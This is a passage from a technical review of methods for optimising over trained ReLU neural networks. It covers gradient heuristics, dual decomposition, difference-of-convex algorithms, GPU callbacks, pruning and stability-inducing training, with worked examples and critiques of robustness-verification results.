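Tong, Zhu and colleagues therefore measure progress by the output. Their algorithm, perturbed projected gradient ascent (PPGA), works as follows:

1. Start from a random input and take projected gradient steps, recording the best input found.
2. Count the improvements that are small relative to the current output.
3. If k small improvements accumulate without a new overall best, add random noise to the best input so far and continue from there.
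4. Stop when time runs out.

The noise in each coordinate is scaled by a chosen constant divided by √n₀, so the length of the noise vector stays about the same for any number of inputs. PPGA searches repeatedly around the best solution it has found so far, whereas Sample-and-MIP draws a fresh random input. Searching locally helps if good solutions cluster together but hurts if the optimum lies far from the current best.

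### Lengthening steps that are too short

The random networks in these experiments have small weights, so the gradient shrinks with depth. If each layer multiplies the gradient's length by 0.4, eight layers reduce it by a factor of about 1,500. A learning rate that suits a shallow network then barely moves the input of a deep one.

A variant, PPGA-LR, estimates the distance to the next region. It runs the network at x and at x + ∇f(x) and compares each neuron's pre-activations. If a pre-activation falls from 0.6 to 0.4, it would reach zero three gradient lengths from x at that rate. One that rises from −0.5 to −0.4 would need five. One that rises from 0.4 to 0.5 is moving away from zero, so PPGA-LR ignores it. The smallest of these values, here u = 3, is the estimated distance in gradient lengths. The estimate is exact if no neuron switches between the two inputs. The extra forward pass can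 up to double the computation per step.

The published rule has two further settings, but with the values that Tong, Zhu and colleagues chose, it simplifies to a step of length γ‖∇f(x)‖ or u, whichever is larger. If the gradient has length 0.01 and γ is 5, the ordinary step is 0.05 long and crosses into the next region. PPGA-LR instead takes a step of length 3, about 100 times the estimated distance to the next region. The rule does not shorten steps that are too long, and with a learning rate of 50,000 both versions did badly.

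### The two-hour comparison

Tong, Zhu and colleagues compared PPGA, PPGA-LR, plain projected gradient ascent and Relax-and-Walk (which they call SimplexWalk) on 36 configurations, combining 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs with two, four, six or eight layers of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 neurons. For each configuration, they generated 20 networks with random weights and gave every method two hours per network on a single processor core.

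Relax-and-Walk led in the three settings with the smallest depth and width, and its relative performance improved as the time limit rose from 30 minutes to two hours. The gradient methods did better on larger networks. PPGA-LR was worse than PPGA at two layers but clearly better at six and eight. The two performed equally well with 10 inputs, and PPGA-LR was better with 100 or 1,000. At a width of 10,000, PPGA's lead over plain gradient ascent narrowed, probably because steps were so slow that restarts had little time to help.

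Fang and Serra draw a rule of thumb from these and the earlier results, which is that the best choice moves from Sample-and-MIP to Relax-and-Walk and then to gradient steps as the number of inputs grows.

The two-hour limit does not include tuning time. For each configuration, Tong, Zhu and colleagues tried 45 combinations of learning rate, noise and k for five minutes each on five separate networks, or almost 19 hours per method. Tuning on separate networks keeps the comparison fair, but someone with only one network to optimise would have to spend that time tuning or guess the settings.

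The tuning may also exaggerate the advantage of PPGA-LR, because it covered learning rates only up to 5. In a case study on a network with six layers of 1,000 neurons, PPGA-LR converged well at 5, while PPGA converged poorly at 5 and 50 and did badly again at 50,000, which leaves 500 and 5,000 as its useful values. The case study ran for only 1,000 steps, so PPGA might have caught up in two hours, but a wider range of learning rates would have been a fairer test on deep networks.

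All the domains were boxes, which suits gradient methods. With general linear constraints, these methods must solve a quadratic program at every step to compute the projection P, whereas Relax-and-Walk can add the constraints to its LP. Tong, Zhu and colleagues did not run a MILP solver and relied on the 2024 comparison with Gurobi, which covered much smaller networks. Every result is therefore relative to the best of four heuristics, because the true maximum is unknown.

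### Other decisions in the model

Many applications also include yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a plant. Gradient ascent can treat such a decision as a number between 0 and 1 and round it at the end, but the rounded plan may break a constraint or have a very different predicted value. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, tested a heuristic of this kind on the problem of allocating water treatments. Across four problem sizes, its result was between 45 and 94 per cent of the exact solver SCIP's.

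Their own method gives the integer program and the network separate copies of the decisions, x and u, and gradually forces the copies to agree. In each round:

1. An integer programming solver chooses x, with the network absent and a penalty for distance from u.
2. Gradient steps choose u to suit the network, with a penalty for distance from x.
3. The multipliers λ, which act as prices on the disagreement, change by ρ(u − x), where ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

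The size of the integer program does not depend on the size of the network, and the computation spent on the network in each round grows only linearly with its number of parameters. The network can also be one with no exact encoding, such as an LSTM, which processes sequences.

A small example shows how much depends on ρ. Let x be a whole number from 0 to 3 and let a two-neuron network compute the cost |x − 1.4|, so the best choice is x = 1, at a cost of 0.4. Start with u and λ at 0 and keep ρ fixed:

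| ρ | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No agreement: x switches between 1 and 2 while u stays at 1.4 | None |
| 2 | Agreement on 1 after two rounds | 0.4 |
| 10 | Agreement on 0 after two rounds | 1.4 |

The penalty ρ must be large enough to bring the copies together but small enough to let them move away from the starting point. Zeng and colleagues start with ρ = 10 and adjust it during the run.

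The method reportedly took 8.7 seconds for 500 water samples and a network with six layers of 128 neurons, compared with at least 900 seconds for SCIP with big-M constraints. Solution quality was about the same wherever SCIP could provide a comparison. With 100 samples, the method finished in under 90 seconds even for 64 layers of 512 neurons. Oddly, it had the most trouble with the smallest networks. Only 40 per cent of runs with two layers of 16 neurons reached agreement within 50 rounds, but every run with at least 16 layers of 128 did. Very deep plain networks are hard to train and may have nearly constant outputs, in which case little would pull u away from x and fast agreement would be weak evidence of a good solution.

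The method gives no dual bound, and its convergence theorem gives little reason to expect convergence. The theorem assumes that the network's contribution to the objective is convex and smooth, which is rarely true of a ReLU network. The theorem is also false as stated. If the network's constraints allow only values of u between 0.4 and 0.6, the theorem's assumptions can still hold, but no whole number x can equal u. The proof treats the multiplier update as lowering a quantity that it actually raises.

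### Difference-of-convex methods

Liu and Dvorkin (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks: Difference-of-Convex Algorithm and Application to Data Center Scheduling*, keep every neuron in the program but drop the binary variables. Each pre-activation still splits into a positive part y and a negative part s, but a penalty ρys in the cost, rather than a binary variable, pushes one of the two to zero. This product is a difference of two convex functions:

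ys = ¼(y + s)² − ¼(y − s)²

The subtracted square makes the problem non-convex. The algorithm replaces the square with its tangent at the current solution, solves the resulting convex program, and repeats from the new solution.

If ρ is too small, the result can have both parts positive, which does not correspond to any real network output. If ρ is too large, convergence is slow and the answer can be poor. Liu and Dvorkin find a starting value by running a random input through the network, solving the LP for its region, and using the LP's dual values to compute how large ρ must be for that solution to remain stationary. They use 1.2 to 2 times this value.

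Liu and Dvorkin tested the algorithm on dividing electricity demand among data centres, using a network to predict the total bill. With two layers of 50 neurons, the algorithm matched Gurobi's optimum of $194,400. With 1,000 neurons in five layers, a problem they considered infeasible to solve exactly, it succeeded in 47 of 50 cases and took about an hour on average. They compared these larger results with randomly sampled allocations, so the savings do not show how close the results were to optimal. The tests had no integer decisions, and their simple constraints would also have suited Relax-and-Walk or PPGA, neither of which Liu and Dvorkin tried.

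The algorithm finds at best a stationary point, and it does not guarantee that, for each neuron, y or s is zero. Tian and So point out that algorithms of this type converge to a weaker kind of critical point than the usual one, and they prove that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard.

DCEmbed, the method of Sreekumar and colleagues, applies the idea to the network as a whole. It writes the network's output as G − H, where G and H are both convex. When minimising, it represents G exactly, using one continuous variable and two linear inequalities per neuron, and replaces H with a tangent. The only integer variables in the resulting program are those of the original model.

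The result depends on the starting point. Suppose we minimise ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) for x between 0 and 4. The minimum is −2, at x = 4. If the search starts at x = 2, the tangent of the subtracted part is 2(x − 1), and the next solution is x = 4. If it starts at x = 0.5, the tangent is 0, so the search moves to x = 0 and stays there, at a value of 0.

On the problem with 800 water samples, the distance from the best known solution, averaged over the run, was 22.6 per cent of the starting distance, compared with 97 per cent for big-M with tightened bounds. On the problem with 4,913 copies of a network, DCEmbed typically found the optimum in 19 seconds, about five times as fast as Gurobi's own embedding tool.

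Sreekumar and colleagues also compared DCEmbed with projected gradient descent on problems with 150 continuous variables and 30 copies of a network. With three layers of 64 neurons, the average remaining distance was 0.72 per cent for DCEmbed and 7.97 per cent for gradient descent. At the largest width, 256, gradient descent did better, as it also does against Relax-and-Walk on large networks. Each DCEmbed step still solves a program that contains every neuron, and the method has no guarantee of convergence or optimality.

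### Evaluating the network by callback

The network can also stay outside the optimisation problem. In *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) give the solver only the network's inputs and outputs. Whenever the solver needs an output or a derivative, it calls PyTorch to compute it on a GPU. The size of the optimisation problem depends on the number of inputs and outputs, not on the layers between them.

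In one test, the solver looked for the smallest change to a handwritten digit that would make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label a probability of at least 60 per cent. Times are in seconds:

| Parameters | Every neuron in the program | Callback, processor only | Callback with GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167,000 | 19 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 million | 348 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 million | 11,536 | 10 | 5 |
| 18 million | More than 5 hours | 63 | 12 |
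| 274 million | No result | 45 | 3 |

In a second test, which scheduled power plants, the network had 592 million parameters and the solver took three seconds. The network was trained on only 110 simulations, so the test measures the solver's speed, not the quality of the schedule. In *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems*, Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2024) found that adding a network of this size to a similar problem made the solver take only 2.5 times as long, provided the solver approximated the second derivatives.

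These networks use smooth activation functions because the solver, IPOPT, needs second derivatives. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and they don't capture the kinks. IPOPT also handles only continuous variables, so integer decisions would need a different solver.

The answers are local optima. For the network with 18 million parameters, the smallest change found for the same problem was 4.7 without the GPU and 4.8 with it. A global solver would need the network's formulas to build a relaxation, and a callback does not expose them. Parker and colleagues suggest giving such a solver linear bounds on the network from a verifier such as CROWN, which could restore a dual bound, but they leave this to future work.

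## Training and pruning networks so that they are easier to optimise over

A modeller who controls the training can change the network instead of the solver. In the experiments by Plate and colleagues described earlier, an ℓ₁ penalty cut Gurobi's time by a factor of about 30 on networks with the same number of neurons. Training can also produce a network with fewer weights or neurons, a tighter relaxation, or a convex shape that needs no binary variables.

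### Removing weights or whole neurons

Pruning deletes the parts of a trained network that contribute least, such as the smallest weights in magnitude pruning. A short period of retraining, called fine-tuning, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

How pruning helps the solver depends on whether it removes individual weights or whole neurons. In the classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, removing 90 per cent of the individual weights leaves 64,700 of 647,000. This makes the constraint matrix far less dense, but the program may still need 1,000 binary variables. Removing half the neurons in each hidden layer instead leaves 261,000 weights but only 500 binary variables.

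At high pruning rates the difference narrows. A neuron that has lost all its incoming weights outputs a constant, so the modeller can add its effect to the next layer's biases and delete the neuron and its binary variable. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, removing 80 per cent of the weights cut the number of binary variables by 13 to 32 per cent, depending on the network's size and shape, and removing 99 per cent cut it by 61 to 98 per cent.

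Cacciola, Frangioni and Lodi (2023), in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks for Constraints Learning*, argue for removing whole neurons. They warn that the irregular gaps left by weight pruning may stop Gurobi from recognising the network's layers and tightening their bounds. They also explain that quantisation, a popular compression method that stores weights with fewer digits, hardly helps here because it changes the program's coefficients but not its variables or constraints.

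Their method adds a penalty for each neuron during training. For a neuron with small weights, the penalty is proportional to the overall size of those weights, so the pull towards zero does not fade as they shrink. With a penalty on squared weights, the pull does fade, which tends to leave many weights small but not zero. After training, they delete every neuron whose weights all lie below a threshold and fine-tune the rest.

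They tested the pruned networks on MNIST digits by searching for the limited change to an image that maximised the score of the second most likely label minus the score of the correct one. The figures are averages over three runs, and a run that reached the 1,800-second limit counts as 1,800 seconds.

| Hidden layers | Neurons kept | Accuracy, unpruned and pruned | Seconds, unpruned and pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
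| 2 of 50 | 78 of 100 | 97.4% and 97.7% | 15 and 3 |
| 2 of 100 | 146 of 200 | 97.9% and 98.0% | 38 and 16 |
| 2 of 200 | 200 of 400 | 98.0% and 98.0% | 1,461 and 24 |
| 6 of 100 | 323 of 600 | 97.7% and 97.4% | 1,031 and 118 |

Only the deepest network lost accuracy. In the third row, halving the number of neurons made the solver about 60 times as fast, and the true factor is larger because two of the three unpruned runs never finished.

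### Pruning and activation bounds

Pruning can also tighten the big-M constants. With interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's pre-activation range is

|w₁| × (width of input 1) + … + |wₙ| × (width of input n)

Setting a weight to zero removes one term from this sum, and a ReLU never makes a range wider, but pruning without retraining can still widen the ranges that later layers receive. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* concludes that it cannot widen any range in the network, which is false as stated. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 2 and 3, has a pre-activation between −4 and −1, so it is always inactive. Deleting the weight for x₂ narrows the pre-activation range to between −1 and 1, but the neuron becomes unstable and its output can reach 1 instead of staying at 0, so later layers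 receive a wider range than before.

The claim does hold when the range of every removed input includes zero, because the new pre-activation range then lies inside the old one. Every hidden neuron's output meets this condition unless the neuron is always active, so exceptions may be uncommon in practice. In the paper's experiments, the average range shrank steadily as pruning increased, even after fine-tuning. Deep networks gained most because errors in interval arithmetic multiply from layer to layer. In the largest deep, narrow networks, the average range was about 10 billion wide before pruning. Training with the penalty used by Cacciola and colleagues and removing 60 per cent of the neurons reduced the average range by up to ten orders of magnitude.

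### Accuracy against solving time

The same paper covers 1,040 trained networks with between 10,000 and 200,000 parameters. Some approximate a test function with several local minima. Others model a chemical plant that makes a hydrogen-rich gas, and the task is to choose two operating settings to maximise the share of hydrogen. Gurobi and the open-source solver HiGHS each had two hours per problem.

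Pruning made the solvers 10 to 10,000 times as fast, with the largest gains on the largest networks. The 200,000-parameter networks for the test function became solvable within the time limit once 60 per cent of the neurons were removed after training with the penalty. Without the penalty, this required removing 80 per cent of the neurons or 99 per cent of the weights. For the chemical plant, large networks that had reached the two-hour limit could be solved within seconds after enough pruning, and their average prediction error mostly stayed below 1 per cent.

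Pruning reduced accuracy least in large networks and in wide, shallow ones. Deep, narrow networks have few neurons per layer, so pruning can cut off an entire path from input to output. In the smallest of these networks, removing 99 per cent of the weights raised the average error by up to 70 percentage points.

Pruning and fine-tuning also take time, but heavy pruning can save more time than it takes if a modeller will solve many problems with the same network. For a single problem, light pruning usually gave the shortest total time for a given accuracy, and the unpruned network was sometimes the best choice where accuracy mattered most. No pruning method was best in every case. Weight pruning gave most of the best combinations of accuracy and speed for the chemical plant, despite the concern that it would keep Gurobi from recognising the network's layers. Both problems have only two inputs,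 however, and the results may not hold for problems with many.

### 1,900 networks for an advertising budget

A network that predicts well can still lead to poor decisions. Fang and Serra examined both prediction accuracy and decision quality in a case study with an invented revenue formula, which let them compare each decision's predicted revenue with its true revenue. A firm divides a budget of 500 among eight advertising channels, such as television and radio, and chooses one of five social media platforms. The formula has diminishing returns to spending in most channels, and each platform has its own best level of spending.

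The study generated 10,000 noisy observations and used 80 per cent for training and the rest for validation. The networks had two hidden layers and came in 19 widths, from 10 to 1,000 neurons per layer. With ten random starts for each width and ten pruning rates from 0 to 90 per cent, this made 1,900 networks.

The best pruning rate rose with width. At a width of 10, any pruning made predictions worse. At widths from 20 to 100, removing 20 to 60 per cent of the weights often helped slightly. At widths of 500 or more, the most accurate networks for their size had lost 80 or 90 per cent of their weights. The largest unpruned networks, with about a million weights, predicted only about as well as small ones.

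Fang and Serra call a combination of width and pruning rate efficient if no other combination has both fewer weights and a smaller prediction error. Of the 190 combinations, 34 were efficient, and these formed a frontier. Along it, larger networks led to decisions with higher true revenue and less optimisation bias, but these gains levelled off while the solving time kept rising. Another 119 combinations were within the frontier's size range, and 104 of them led to lower true revenue than the frontier did at the same number of weights.

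Prediction error was a good but imperfect guide to decision quality. Its logarithm had a correlation of −0.95 with true revenue on the frontier and −0.79 across all the combinations compared. A modeller cannot observe true revenue in practice, so Fang and Serra suggest watching the predicted revenue of the chosen plan. Predicted revenue fell slowly towards the true value as the networks grew, so once it stops falling, a larger network may not be worth the extra solving time.

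Weight count can be misleading when comparing solving times. A network of width 1,000 with 90 per cent of its weights removed has about 102,000 weights, roughly the same as an unpruned network of width 310. But it has 2,000 hidden neurons instead of 620, so it needs up to three times as many binary variables.

The study is limited to one synthetic problem with a single budget, solved with an old version of Gurobi, 9.5.2. Its spending data cover the full range of each channel evenly, whereas a real firm's records would cluster around its past decisions and leave gaps where an optimiser could exploit prediction errors. The pruned networks also received up to 200 more passes through the training data than the unpruned ones, so the extra training may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

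### Adding stability to the training objective

Training normally minimises a loss that measures prediction errors. Adding a penalty to the loss makes training give up some accuracy in exchange for another property. The ℓ₁ penalty makes more neurons stable only as a side effect. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, target stability directly. For each neuron with activation bounds l and u, they add a multiple of

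−tanh(1 + ul)

where tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. The product ul is negative when the neuron is unstable and positive when both bounds have the same sign. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) on the unit square, the bounds are −1.5 and 0.5, so the penalty is −0.24. Lowering the bias to −2.5 makes both bounds negative and reduces the penalty to −0.98. Simply counting the unstable neurons would not work, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged and so gives gradient descent no direction.

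The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training and never misses an unstable neuron.

Xiao and colleagues added their techniques one at a time to an MNIST classifier and verified it with Tjeng and colleagues' MILP verifier, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The time limit was an hour per image for the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the other rows.

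| Training | Accuracy | Proved robust | Solver time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Plus an ℓ₁ penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Plus removal of tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| Plus removal of ReLUs that rarely change state | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Plus the stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 s |

The ordinary ℓ₁ penalty accounts for most of the improvement. The stability penalty then makes the solver 13 times as fast, but the total time falls by a smaller factor because building each program took another 4 to 10 seconds. If building took 4 seconds for both networks, the total time would fall from 10.4 to 4.5 seconds.

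On CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8/255, the penalty reduced accuracy more, from 51 to 40 per cent, while the share of images proved robust rose from 7 to 20 per cent. The share that withstood a strong attack fell from 31 to 27 per cent. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 7 and 31 per cent without the penalty and between 20 and 27 per cent with it. The network trained with the penalty is easier to verify but could be less robust.

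### Penalising a loose relaxation

A network can have few unstable neurons and still have a loose relaxation. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (April 2026) directly penalises the gap between the optimum of the linear relaxation and the true optimum. Its penalties together approximate how this gap changes with each network parameter, so gradient descent can reduce the gap along with the prediction error. The tests covered standard functions with several local minima and a planning problem with decisions before and after an uncertain outcome. Solving times fell by up to four orders of magnitude compared with networks trained without any penalty, and accuracy remained competitive. However, an ordinary ℓ₁ penalty already achieves a large speed-up over such networks.

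The strength of every penalty needs tuning. In *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, an ℓ₁ penalty of 0.0001 raised the prediction error of weight-pruned networks by a median of 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for an equally strong penalty on squared weights. At a strength of 0.01, both penalties ruined the network. A modeller can start with a very weak penalty, since even the smallest ℓ₁ penalty that Plate and colleagues tested made the solver much faster.

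Plate and colleagues also propose shrinking a trained network's big-M constants by rescaling its neurons. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing the next layer's weights for that neuron by c cancels the change. They choose these factors to minimise the total absolute size of the weights and biases. In a ten-layer network, this reduced the hidden layers' constants to about the level achieved by solving LPs. But each constant shrinks in proportion to the variable it limits, so the relaxation is just as loose. Rescaling can help only by changing how the solver handles numbers of different sizes.

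### Networks that are convex in their inputs

A more drastic change restricts the network to convex functions. Fang and Serra list these input-convex networks, introduced by Amos and colleagues in 2017, among the ways to make constraint learning more efficient. The weights in the first layer can have any sign, but every weight that multiplies a hidden neuron's output must be nonnegative. Later layers may also receive the original inputs directly, with weights of any sign. The network is convex because a sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex, and so is the maximum of a convex function and zero.

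Minimising such a network needs no binary variables. For each neuron, the program keeps only y ≥ g and y ≥ 0, where g is the pre-activation. These constraints allow y to be too large, but raising y can never lower the network's output, so the true output at any input is at most the value in the linear program. The minimum of the linear program is therefore the true minimum. For example, a network that computes |x − 1.4| as ReLU(x − 1.4) + ReLU(1.4 − x) leads to the program

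minimise y₁ + y₂, with y₁ ≥ x − 1.4, y₂ ≥ 1.4 − x, and both at least 0

The solution is x = 1.4, with a value of 0. The same encoding works for a constraint that keeps the output below a limit, such as a maximum cost or toxicity. If some decision variables must be whole numbers, the program is still a MILP, but the network adds no binary variables.

Maximising the same network again requires the big-M constraints and binary variables, because without them y₁ and y₂ could grow without limit. No encoding can avoid this difficulty in general. Suppose a network adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| for every linked pair of points in a diagram, with each x between 0 and 1. This network is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every x is 0 or 1. The maximum is the largest number of links that can be cut by dividing the points into two groups. Finding it is an NP-hard problem called max-cut.

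Convex networks suit costs to be minimised and, with the signs reversed, revenues with diminishing returns. A convex network cannot represent a function with several separate local minima, however much data it is trained on.

It is also a poor fit for classification. To verify an image labelled A against label B, the verifier minimises A's score minus B's score, which a linear program can do exactly if this difference is convex. But for an image labelled B, the verifier minimises B's score minus A's, which is then concave. Both differences are convex only if they are linear, which makes the boundary between the two labels flat.

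### A pruned stand-in for a fixed network

Sometimes the network cannot be changed because somebody else trained it or it is already in use. In *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) still use pruning in this case, but only to generate candidate inputs. They prune a copy of the network, give the copy to the solver, and run the input from each feasible solution through the original network. For verification, they stop as soon as the original misclassifies an input. For maximisation, they keep the input that gives the highest output from the original.

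Suppose two inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the original network's score difference is

ReLU(x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.5) − 0.6

Pruning the smaller weight gives ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) − 0.6, whose maximum is −0.1 at x₁ = 1 for any value of x₂. If the solver returns (1, 0.8), the original network outputs 0.06, so this input is a counterexample for the original network, although not for the pruned one. If the solver returns (1, 0), the original network outputs −0.1 and the search must continue.

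Pham and colleagues tested the method on 160 problems with classifiers of digits and clothing, each with two or four hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Gurobi had five minutes per problem. The table shows how often the pruned copy led to a counterexample sooner than solving the original program did, excluding fine-tuning time.

| What they pruned | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
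| Weights, no fine-tuning | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Weights, with fine-tuning | 65.6% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| Neurons, no fine-tuning | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Neurons, with fine-tuning | 59.4% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 46.3% |

Fine-tuning brought little benefit at low pruning rates, and when the time it takes is included, solving the original program is generally faster. When neurons were pruned, fine-tuning made the results worse, apparently because it moved the pruned copy further from the original network. Without fine-tuning, some heavily pruned copies classified images hardly better than random guessing. They could still help, because the copy is only used to find promising inputs, which are then checked on the original network.

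The results were weaker for maximising the output of networks with random weights. With 95 per cent of the weights removed and a time limit of ten minutes, the pruned copy led to a better solution for 80 per cent of the networks with 200 neurons per layer, but for only 33 per cent of those with 50. Both experiments compared this approach with running Gurobi on the original network. Gradient search, which does not build a mixed-integer program, would be a stronger baseline on the larger networks.

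Cacciola and colleagues saw similar transfer between networks. When they allowed larger changes to the image, the solver found an adversarial input for each of their 12 pruned networks, and each input also fooled the unpruned network with the same starting architecture. Gurobi had found no adversarial inputs for the three unpruned six-layer networks in half an hour.

### Which network a proof covers

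A counterexample found on the pruned network also holds for the original if a forward pass through the original confirms it, but a proof that the pruned network is robust does not apply to the original. In the example above, the pruned network's score difference never exceeds −0.1, so a solver can prove it robust, but the original's score difference reaches 0.1 at (1, 1), so the original is not robust. When the method of Pham and colleagues finds no counterexample, it therefore cannot show that the original is robust, even if the solver has finished searching the pruned network.

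Carrying a proof over from the pruned copy to the original requires a proven limit δ on how far their outputs can differ for any allowed input. The original's maximum is then at most the copy's maximum plus δ. Here δ is 0.2, so the original's maximum is at most 0.1, which correctly leaves robustness unproved. For a real network, finding a tight δ means optimising over both networks at once, including the original that pruning was meant to avoid. Lossless compression is an exception, because the two networks agree on the whole domain and δ is 0.

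A developer who prunes or retrains a network to make it verifiable has to deploy that version, with whatever accuracy it has lost, because the proof does not cover the original. Any later fine-tuning requires a new proof. In constraint learning, by contrast, the original network was itself only an approximation, so the modeller can discard it and judge the pruned one directly by its predictions and the decisions it leads to.
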